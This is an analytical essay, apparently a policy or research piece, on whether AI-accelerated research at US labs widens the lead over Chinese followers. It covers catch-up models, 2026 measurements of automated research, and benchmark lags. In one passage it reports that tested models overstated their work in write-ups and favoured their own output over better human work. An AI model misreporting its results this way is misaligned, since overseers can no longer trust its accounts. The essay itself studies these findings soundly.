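The gap widens from the first month, and more than half of it appears in the last three months. At the start, the leader's AI makes research 14 per cent more productive than the follower's AI does, and by the end 4.4 times as productive. The final gap equals more than four years of work at the leader's opening pace.

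Meanwhile, the calendar lag shrinks by about a month. The catch-up time also falls, from 12 months to a low of 9.9 in Gan's results, because more chips and better AI speed up the follower's own research. Someone comparing when Chinese and American models reached the same capability would see China slowly catching up, even as the leader's advantage in capability grew elevenfold.

The lag shrinks because the follower learns faster when the gap is larger, and when the leader accelerates, most of the gap is the leader's latest and fastest progress. By month 18, the follower is advancing about a third faster than the leader was at the same level.

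Gan's equation also implies a limit on the lag. If the leader moves at a steady pace v and the follower's own research at a steady pace a, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. Dividing by v gives the lag:

lag = (1 − a/v) / δ

The lag stays below 1/δ, or 9.4 months, however large v becomes. With the model's starting values, it would settle at 8.2 months. If the leader then became ten times as fast, the gap would eventually grow about elevenfold, but the lag would rise only to 9.3 months. The length of the takeoff also has little effect on the final lag. When Gan extends the takeoff to 36 months and refits the model to the same lag and catch-up time, the equations still give a final lag of about five months, with a gap of 0.54.

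The limit depends on the generous assumption that the follower can copy more each month as the gap grows. A follower that absorbs a tenth of the gap every month has to absorb eleven times as much at the end of the takeoff as at the start, because the gap is eleven times as large. That might happen if the follower's own AI helped it study and reproduce the leader's methods, but it is less plausible if learning depends on hiring people, reading papers or stealing files.

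### Cutting the follower's research or its learning

Gan tests several ways to slow the follower, again with the leader halted at the start. The follower's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.5 if its own research speed is cut by a quarter, to 13.3 if the growth of its research capacity is halved, and to 14.9 if its learning rate is halved. Gan uses the research cuts to represent hardware restrictions and the learning cut to represent better protection of algorithms. Small cuts of equal proportion have about the same effect. For example, reducing either research or learning by a tenth adds about 0.6 months.

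These figures measure how long the follower takes to catch up once the leader stops. The equations give a different ranking when both sides run at full speed. The table shows the calendar lag in months for that case, starting from a six-month lag and changing one assumption at a time.

| Follower | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Own research cut by a quarter | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
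| Learning rate halved | 7.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Learns only from the leader's models of three months earlier | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Learning stays at its initial monthly amount | 6.9 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| No learning | 10.7 | 15.1 | 19.0 |
| No learning, but the leader's compute | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The capability gap widens in every row, reaching between 0.39 and 1.01 by month 18. The lag grows substantially only when something restricts learning. A follower that learns nothing makes as much progress in 18 months as the leader makes in about five. If the follower keeps learning but its monthly learning is capped at the initial amount, its lag almost doubles.

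In Gan's equation, the follower learns from the leader's best model as soon as it exists, even if the leader has not released it. Adding a short delay before the follower can study the leader's models has much the same effect as halving the learning rate.

In the second row, chip restrictions have almost no effect in a race, largely because of how Gan set up the model. The follower does very little research of its own to begin with, and learning from the leader requires no compute. In reality, a company that discovers how a rival trained a model still needs chips to train its own. If a shortage of chips also slowed learning, restrictions would have a larger effect than the table shows.

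In the last row, a follower with as many chips as the leader cuts a six-month lag to less than two months without any copying. In Forethought's model, equally equipped rivals stay six months apart because their chips are fixed. Gan lets both stocks of chips double every six months, so the follower has more compute at each stage of progress than the leader had at that stage, and the lag shrinks.

### Two catch-up rates

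Gan's learning rate is much higher than the catch-up rates in Sytsma's simulation. At 0.106 a month, learning alone would halve a fixed gap in ln 2/0.106 ≈ 6.5 months. For the technology gap, the fastest convergence Sytsma considers is 0.30 a year, which halves the gap in about 2.3 years. Over an 18-month takeoff, Gan's rate would close 85 per cent of a fixed gap and Sytsma's fastest 36 per cent.

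The two rates apply to different gaps. Gan's gap is in frontier capability, meaning what the best models can do. Sytsma's is in technology across the whole economy, meaning how much AI and other methods raise output per unit of labour, leaving aside how widely people use them. Sytsma's rate is also the effect of copying minus any research advantage that the lead itself brings, while Gan's counts only learning. Both could be right, because a Chinese company might match an American model within a year while Chinese industry took several years to match what American industry produced with such models.

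The size of a lasting lead depends heavily on the copying rate. In Sytsma's calculation, automated research gives the leader an extra 2.1 log units of economy-wide technology a year before any copying. If that gain continued indefinitely and copying removed 0.30 of the gap each year, the leader's technology would settle at about 1,100 times the follower's. At Gan's rate, the ratio would be about five. This second figure probably overstates the follower's strength, because it applies a frontier rate to a whole economy.

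The fast-follower reply is therefore more persuasive about models than about economies. If the main danger is what a government could do with the best model, for example in cyberspace, the frontier rate is the relevant one, and a rival might reach the same level within months. A short lag between models is less reassuring if the main danger is a growing gap in income and industrial power, because the slower rate then matters more.

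Past releases are not enough to determine which learning rate is correct. We can measure the calendar lag from them, but nobody has observed the catch-up time because American companies have never stopped. A change in the leader's pace would be more informative. If American research speeds up and Chinese companies keep absorbing a constant share of the gap, the lag should stay below about nine months even as the gap grows. If they can absorb only a constant amount, the lag should keep growing.

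## What the 2026 measurements of automated AI research show

Forethought, Sytsma and Gan each assume that AI speeds up research at the leading company, then work out what happens to a rival. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and several outside evaluators published measurements of that speed-up. Some measurements count the research tasks that AI agents can finish. An agent is a model that works through a job by itself, writing and running code as it goes. Other measurements track how fast a company's models improve. The gains on tasks are much larger than the gains in overall progress.

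### Agents at work inside OpenAI

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, whereas before June the agents had run for less total time than people worked. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. The heaviest users use $23,000 of AI a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

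Spending shows how much researchers use agents but not how much they benefit, so the follow-up also estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

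These estimates come from real work, which is both their main strength and their main weakness. In its September analysis, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each session succeeded, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate can rise as they learn which tasks suit an agent, even if the agents are no better. It can also understate the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder tasks as they improve. OpenAI does find that researchers delegate longer and more demanding tasks over time, so the success rate probably understates the improvement, though sorting the tasks by length removes part of this effect.

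People still provide most of the direction. In the six months to July, they intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It said it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

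### Longer tasks and better experiments

Outside evaluators can give every model the same tasks, which avoids the problem of researchers choosing the tasks. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

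That is a tenfold increase each year. But the tasks are largely software tasks whose answers a program can check, and a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. A researcher also has to decide which tasks are worth doing.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested that skill more directly by giving models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in programming ability did not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

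Eight problems are a small sample, but the result is some of the first evidence for Forethought's claim that AI researchers could save compute by choosing better experiments.

### Where agents fail as researchers

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models overstated their work in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the method. Such a test is hard to repeat because a published discovery usually ends up in the next generation of models' training data.

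For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. In November Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to check other systems' research.

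AI agents often fall short of professional standards even in programming, where they perform best. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests (METR, *Notes*).

So agents are good at reaching a goal that someone has already defined and can measure, and much worse at finding a new idea or judging whether a result is good. *TasteVal* only partly contradicts this, since its models had to choose good experiments but not come up with the problem. Epoch's October test may come closest of these to testing the kind of discovery that makes one company's methods better than another's. But it covers a single discovery, and the two models that failed it are no longer the best available.

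### From faster tasks to faster research

Doubling an agent's success rate does not double a researcher's speed. For example, a researcher might spend a quarter of an hour giving a three-hour task to an agent and checking the result, then do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. With OpenAI's March success rate of 23 per cent, the task takes 0.25 + 0.77 × 3 ≈ 2.6 hours on average. With October's 46 per cent, it takes 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 1.9 hours. The researcher is then about 1.6 times as fast as someone without an agent, up from 1.2 times in March. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because even a failed attempt may produce useful code.

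The gain for a whole project is smaller still if some steps cannot go faster. Suppose a project used to take ten weeks, one step after another: one week to plan it, four to write the code, three to run experiments on the company's chips and two to analyse the results and decide what to do next.

| What AI changes | Plan | Code | Experiments | Analysis | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
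| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Coding is eight times as fast | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Coding takes no time | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| All human work takes no time | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |
| The same, and experiments need 2.3 times less compute | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 7.7 |

Making coding instant rather than eight times as fast saves only half a week. Even if AI did all the human work instantly, the three weeks of experiments would limit the speed-up to 3.3 times. Starting more projects at once doesn't raise that limit if they all wait for the same chips. The *TasteVal* result could matter more than any gain in coding because better choices of experiment shorten the step that limits the whole project (last row).

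OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and compute to matter more as other obstacles disappear. An episode in August suggests that its researchers already want to run more experiments than its chips allow. When the company restricted work on its new Astra models for security reasons, the compute those models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but agents cannot account for all of the increase, because the company also had more chips.

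Anthropic's staff have increased their output of code even more sharply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, and that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from this increase that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' total output, provided that a line of code is still worth as much as before (Kwa, 2026). Other METR staff disagree.

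How much extra code speeds up research depends on how far it can make up for a shortage of everything else. In a simple formula that multiplies the two inputs together, with coding as a third of the work, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice, as much research. If coding is half of the work, it gives 2.8 times as much. But each piece of code may need a fixed amount of other work to go with it. In that case, as a reader of Kwa's note pointed out, if the other work took up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double the output of code. An eightfold rise is well beyond that limit, so either researchers can replace much of their other work with more code, or a good deal of the new code is worth less than the old.

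For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked researchers how much faster AI had made them. In a review published that May, METR (2026) concluded that the answers provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier studies had found that people are bad at estimating this effect. METR (2026) also ran a controlled experiment in which software developers submitted tasks that they might then have to do without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Since those are the tasks where AI helps most, METR considers its estimate of the speed-up likely to be too low.

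### The pace at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic looked at whether the company's models were improving faster, rather than at individual tasks. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated the true speed-up at about two and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

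In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

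Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that many people at METR did not expect a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The estimate is more credible because they did not expect it.

It also depends on the choice of data. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

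Some of the apparent doubling may come from a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its Opus line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fitted the data well, but only together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, a speed-up of about 60 per cent. The released models alone could also fit a jump with no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models are evidence against that.

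METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI, though Tadepalli disputes how much. A pseudonymous November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers another explanation. It observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models didn't double until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have reached the same stage a year later.

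Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. But nostalgebraist's account doesn't explain the more recent evidence that METR examined and Anthropic redacted, and outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

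If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is better evidence about followers than about automated research. Anthropic would have needed about a year to adopt a method that OpenAI had found first, and by November 2026 its best model was slightly ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch's index. Both companies are American and have plenty of chips, so a Chinese follower might not be able to do the same.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

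OpenAI has published a different measure of its progress, pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI reported the loss, as log-perplexity, for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the data and compute used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown instead.

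The sevenfold ratio overstates how much research at OpenAI has sped up, partly because the loss had barely moved for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, since most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which the record leaves out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

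Human research may also explain the sudden fall in loss in 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved those problems and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, using a large stock of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this account is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, whereas it should keep falling fast if AI is doing more and more of the research. OpenAI's next internal model improves on GPT-6.2 again, but one more model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

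There are also doubts about the measurement. The held-out sample is small, the company changed how it divides text into fragments during the period, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks that possible but unlikely. OpenAI's loss has also broken from its trend while two broad indices of capability have not. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggested that this might be because models differ in how well they use a long stretch of written reasoning, so predicting the next fragment better need not improve finished work equally. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that METR offers this as a hypothesis.

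The record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster in 2026, but weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement. It provides little evidence of how fast OpenAI's finished models are improving. The best available figure for overall progress at a leading company is METR's estimate for Anthropic, a roughly twofold speed-up with a wide margin of error. That supports the first premise of the compounding argument, but it is near the bottom of Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up at full automation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

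### What a doubled pace would do to the lead

All of these figures come from American companies or from tests of individual models. They show that the leaders are speeding up, but whether the lead grows also depends on what the followers did in the same period. If the follower is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace, for example, the gap a year later depends on how much the follower has sped up too.

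| Follower during that year | Capability gap (years of progress at the old pace) | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 1.5 | 9 months |
| Doubles its pace six months after the leader | 1.0 | 6 months |
| Doubles its pace at the same time as the leader | 0.5 | 3 months |

American measurements would look the same in all three cases. A follower that gets the same research tools at the same time even halves its lag, because it uses them to repeat work that the leader did without them.

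Followers can get some of the speed-up from what the leaders publish, and the leaders think this information is useful to rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the loss record shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but decided that common safety standards mattered more. Anthropic chose instead to redact METR's evidence because the evidence could speed up other developers. If reading a report could speed up a rival, some of Anthropic's acceleration comes from methods that others could copy.

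OpenAI's scale of agent use would be harder to copy. A company with a thousand researchers, each using an average of $2,400 of AI a day, would use about $600 million worth in a working year, which is more than DeepSeek's reported annual revenue. Running its own models would cost the company less than the list price, but it would still need chips that it could not then use for experiments or customers.

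Evidence for the Chinese side of the comparison has to come from the dates on which Chinese models matched American ones, and a change in the lag will be hard to detect from those dates. If the leader's pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 instead of two, a follower whose pace hasn't risen would go from six months behind to less than eight within a year. That increase is smaller than the range in the AI Futures Project's estimate of the current American lead, which is four to eight months.

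## From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro: how long China has taken to catch up

If the fast-follower argument is right that copying is easy, Chinese companies should keep matching American models within months even after American research speeds up. The Chinese releases since January 2025 provide a test. Most are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so outsiders can measure them without the developer's help.

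### Two years of releases

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. Chinese companies took longer to match OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. According to Epoch AI, no Chinese model had passed it by December. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher in late January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release, with 148.2 to o3's 147.3 on a later version of Epoch AI's capability index. That difference is well within the margin of error.

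Three months later, Stanford University's annual AI Index reported that the gap had largely closed. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the figures behind this. In February 2025, R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 per cent on a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. In March 2026, the best Chinese model on the ranking, Dola-Seed-2.0, trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.7 per cent. The gap on this ranking had therefore grown from about 6 points to about 40. A 40-point lead is small, since under the usual formula for such ratings people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The 0.4 and 2.7 per cent figures mean little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the 2.7 per cent to 1.6 without changing how the models compare.

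DeepSeek then previewed V4 in April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had reduced the gap to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

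In July, K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot launched K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot did not build a new model from scratch.

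### Counting the lag in days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), measures how long major open-weight models took to match proprietary ones. Each model's lag is the number of days from when a publicly available proprietary model first had an equal or higher score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

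| Open-weight model | Country | Weights public | Proprietary models reached its score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

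The Chinese models' lag halved between R1 and K3.1 Pro. In the 100 days between its last two releases, Moonshot covered 131 days of progress at the American frontier. Among the American rows, Llama's lag of 71 days shows that a short lag is neither new nor unique to China. An American company with plenty of chips can also be further behind than a Chinese one, as Ergo was at 175 days.

These figures measure each follower's lag on the day it released a model, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. K3 was 194 days behind the day before its successor's release. If Moonshot released a model every 100 days, each 64 days behind on release, its average lag would be 114 days.

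The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, when it was only 52 days behind. This is arguably the better date for a race between countries, since a company can benefit from its own model without publishing the weights.

On 3 December the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, while K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo scored 323. K3.1 Pro was therefore 14 points and about three months ahead of Ergo, and 31 points and about three months behind the frontier. If a point means the same at both levels, a three-month gap had come to represent more than twice as much capability. An accelerating frontier would produce this pattern, but so could a single unusually strong release.

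### Why other indexes give longer lags

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months and reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch's gap is longer than Raschka's because Epoch measures it every day, not only on release days.

Epoch AI has separately compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. It found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure uses a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. Noisier tests therefore make the lag look shorter, because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better. If the open model's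 estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

The average gap in that study was 8 points. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points equals about seven months. So a single index gives estimates of four, six or seven months for the same group of models.

Even the lag of a single model can be ambiguous, because the top score rises in jumps. Moonshot's K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag was eight months if measured from the release of GPT-5, or five months if measured from that of Gemini 3 Pro.

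The choice of index matters more than any of these rules. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured K3's lag the day after its launch. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, for which scaling01 estimated a score from early results. At the time, the Artificial Analysis index gave more than half its weight to agents and short coding tasks, where K3 is strong. Epoch's index combines a broader set of tests and adjusts for their difficulty. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

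The trends also differ. If they continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis scores, but never on Epoch's index. On the Epoch trend, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it and about eight months after scaling01 made the forecast, so the expected catch-up time was longer than the calendar lag.

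### New tests and new models

K3.1 Pro's ranking fell in the weeks after its launch. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that on 23 October it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that by early December it was twelfth, with 47 points to the leader's 65. A reader who saw only the two rankings might conclude that the American lead had grown sixfold in six weeks.

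Most of that change came from new tests. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of the index, and the gap between the same two models grew from three points to 12.

| | Old version, 23 October | Version 5, 27 October | Version 5.0.2, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Opus 5.5: 58 | Opus 5.5: 58 | Fable 5.2: 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | 47 |
| Gap | 3 | 12 | 18 |

The gap grew by 15 points, nine from new tests and six from new American models. Only the six points from new models reflect a change in the competition. The other nine correct the earlier estimate if the new tests are better, and otherwise reflect a change in what the index measures.

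Since the revision, tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60 per cent of the index, which limits how much developers can gain by training on the questions. Artificial Analysis had already begun this change in September "to prevent gaming". The new tests also involve longer and more realistic work. K3.1 Pro may have lost ground because Moonshot had tuned it to the old tests, because it is worse at difficult work, or both, and the total score does not show which.

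In FrontierCode 2.0, one of the new tests, models attempt 132 private coding tasks from real open-source projects, and a change earns credit only if the project's maintainers would accept it. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 25.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7, while a smaller DeepSeek model reached 28. So a Chinese model can outscore an American one even when the questions are private. On the whole index, though, the best open-weight models that people could already download scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5.

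### Tuning to known tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has looked for the same effect in individual Chinese models. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup.

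In software, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test, V4 scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. PortBench is better at separating strong models from adequate ones, while the public test has become too easy. OpenAI's own small model, GPT-5.4 mini, shows almost the same pattern as V4, with 73 per cent on the public test and 41 on the private one. Tuning for the public test may still play a part, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private tests, but the scores in CAISI's table can be explained without tuning.

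Outside testing also found GLM-5.2 to be further behind than Z.ai's claims suggested. The company placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, the latter less than three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, and that its skill in cyberattacks matched a model from February, about four months old.

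### Models outsiders cannot test

All these lags are measured from the day an American company made a model available, but the company can have the capability months earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April for a restricted group, and released the similarly capable Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 when Moonshot published the weights, 148 days (about five months) after Fable 5's release. If Mythos Preview was no better than Fable 5, K3.1 Pro overtook it too, 211 days after Anthropic announced it and 253 days (more than eight months) after Anthropic's staff first had it.

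Anthropic's researchers could use the model in their own work throughout that period, so the internal date is the one that matters for the compounding argument. Moonshot must also have had K3.1 Pro for some time before launching it, but nobody outside the company knows how long. The public lag understates the internal one only if American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do. scaling01 thinks they do, partly because American companies test more thoroughly for safety.

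The lag can therefore shrink without any Chinese progress if American companies delay their releases. In scaling01's view, OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their best models when K3 came out, because of legal uncertainty about those models' dangerous capabilities. K3 dropped to ninth place in mid-September, after several new American models had come out.

### Performance on longer work

Average scores can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing bodies, tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven times. In a test of building attacks on Google's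 Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none.

Chris McGuire, in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in cyberattacks. That is much longer than the few weeks suggested by K3's overall ranking, but open models have been catching up. The British institute puts them four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

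The followers have clearly improved at commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. K3 also matched Fable 5 on a test of writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run efficiently on chips, a skill directly useful for automating research.

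Even with models that score as well as American ones, China would have a smaller automated workforce. It has fewer chips, and scaling01 reports that K3 needs more reasoning than American models to get the same results, so each copy uses more computing power.

### Has the lag changed since research sped up?

METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, so the useful comparison is between China's lags before and after that date, measured the same way.

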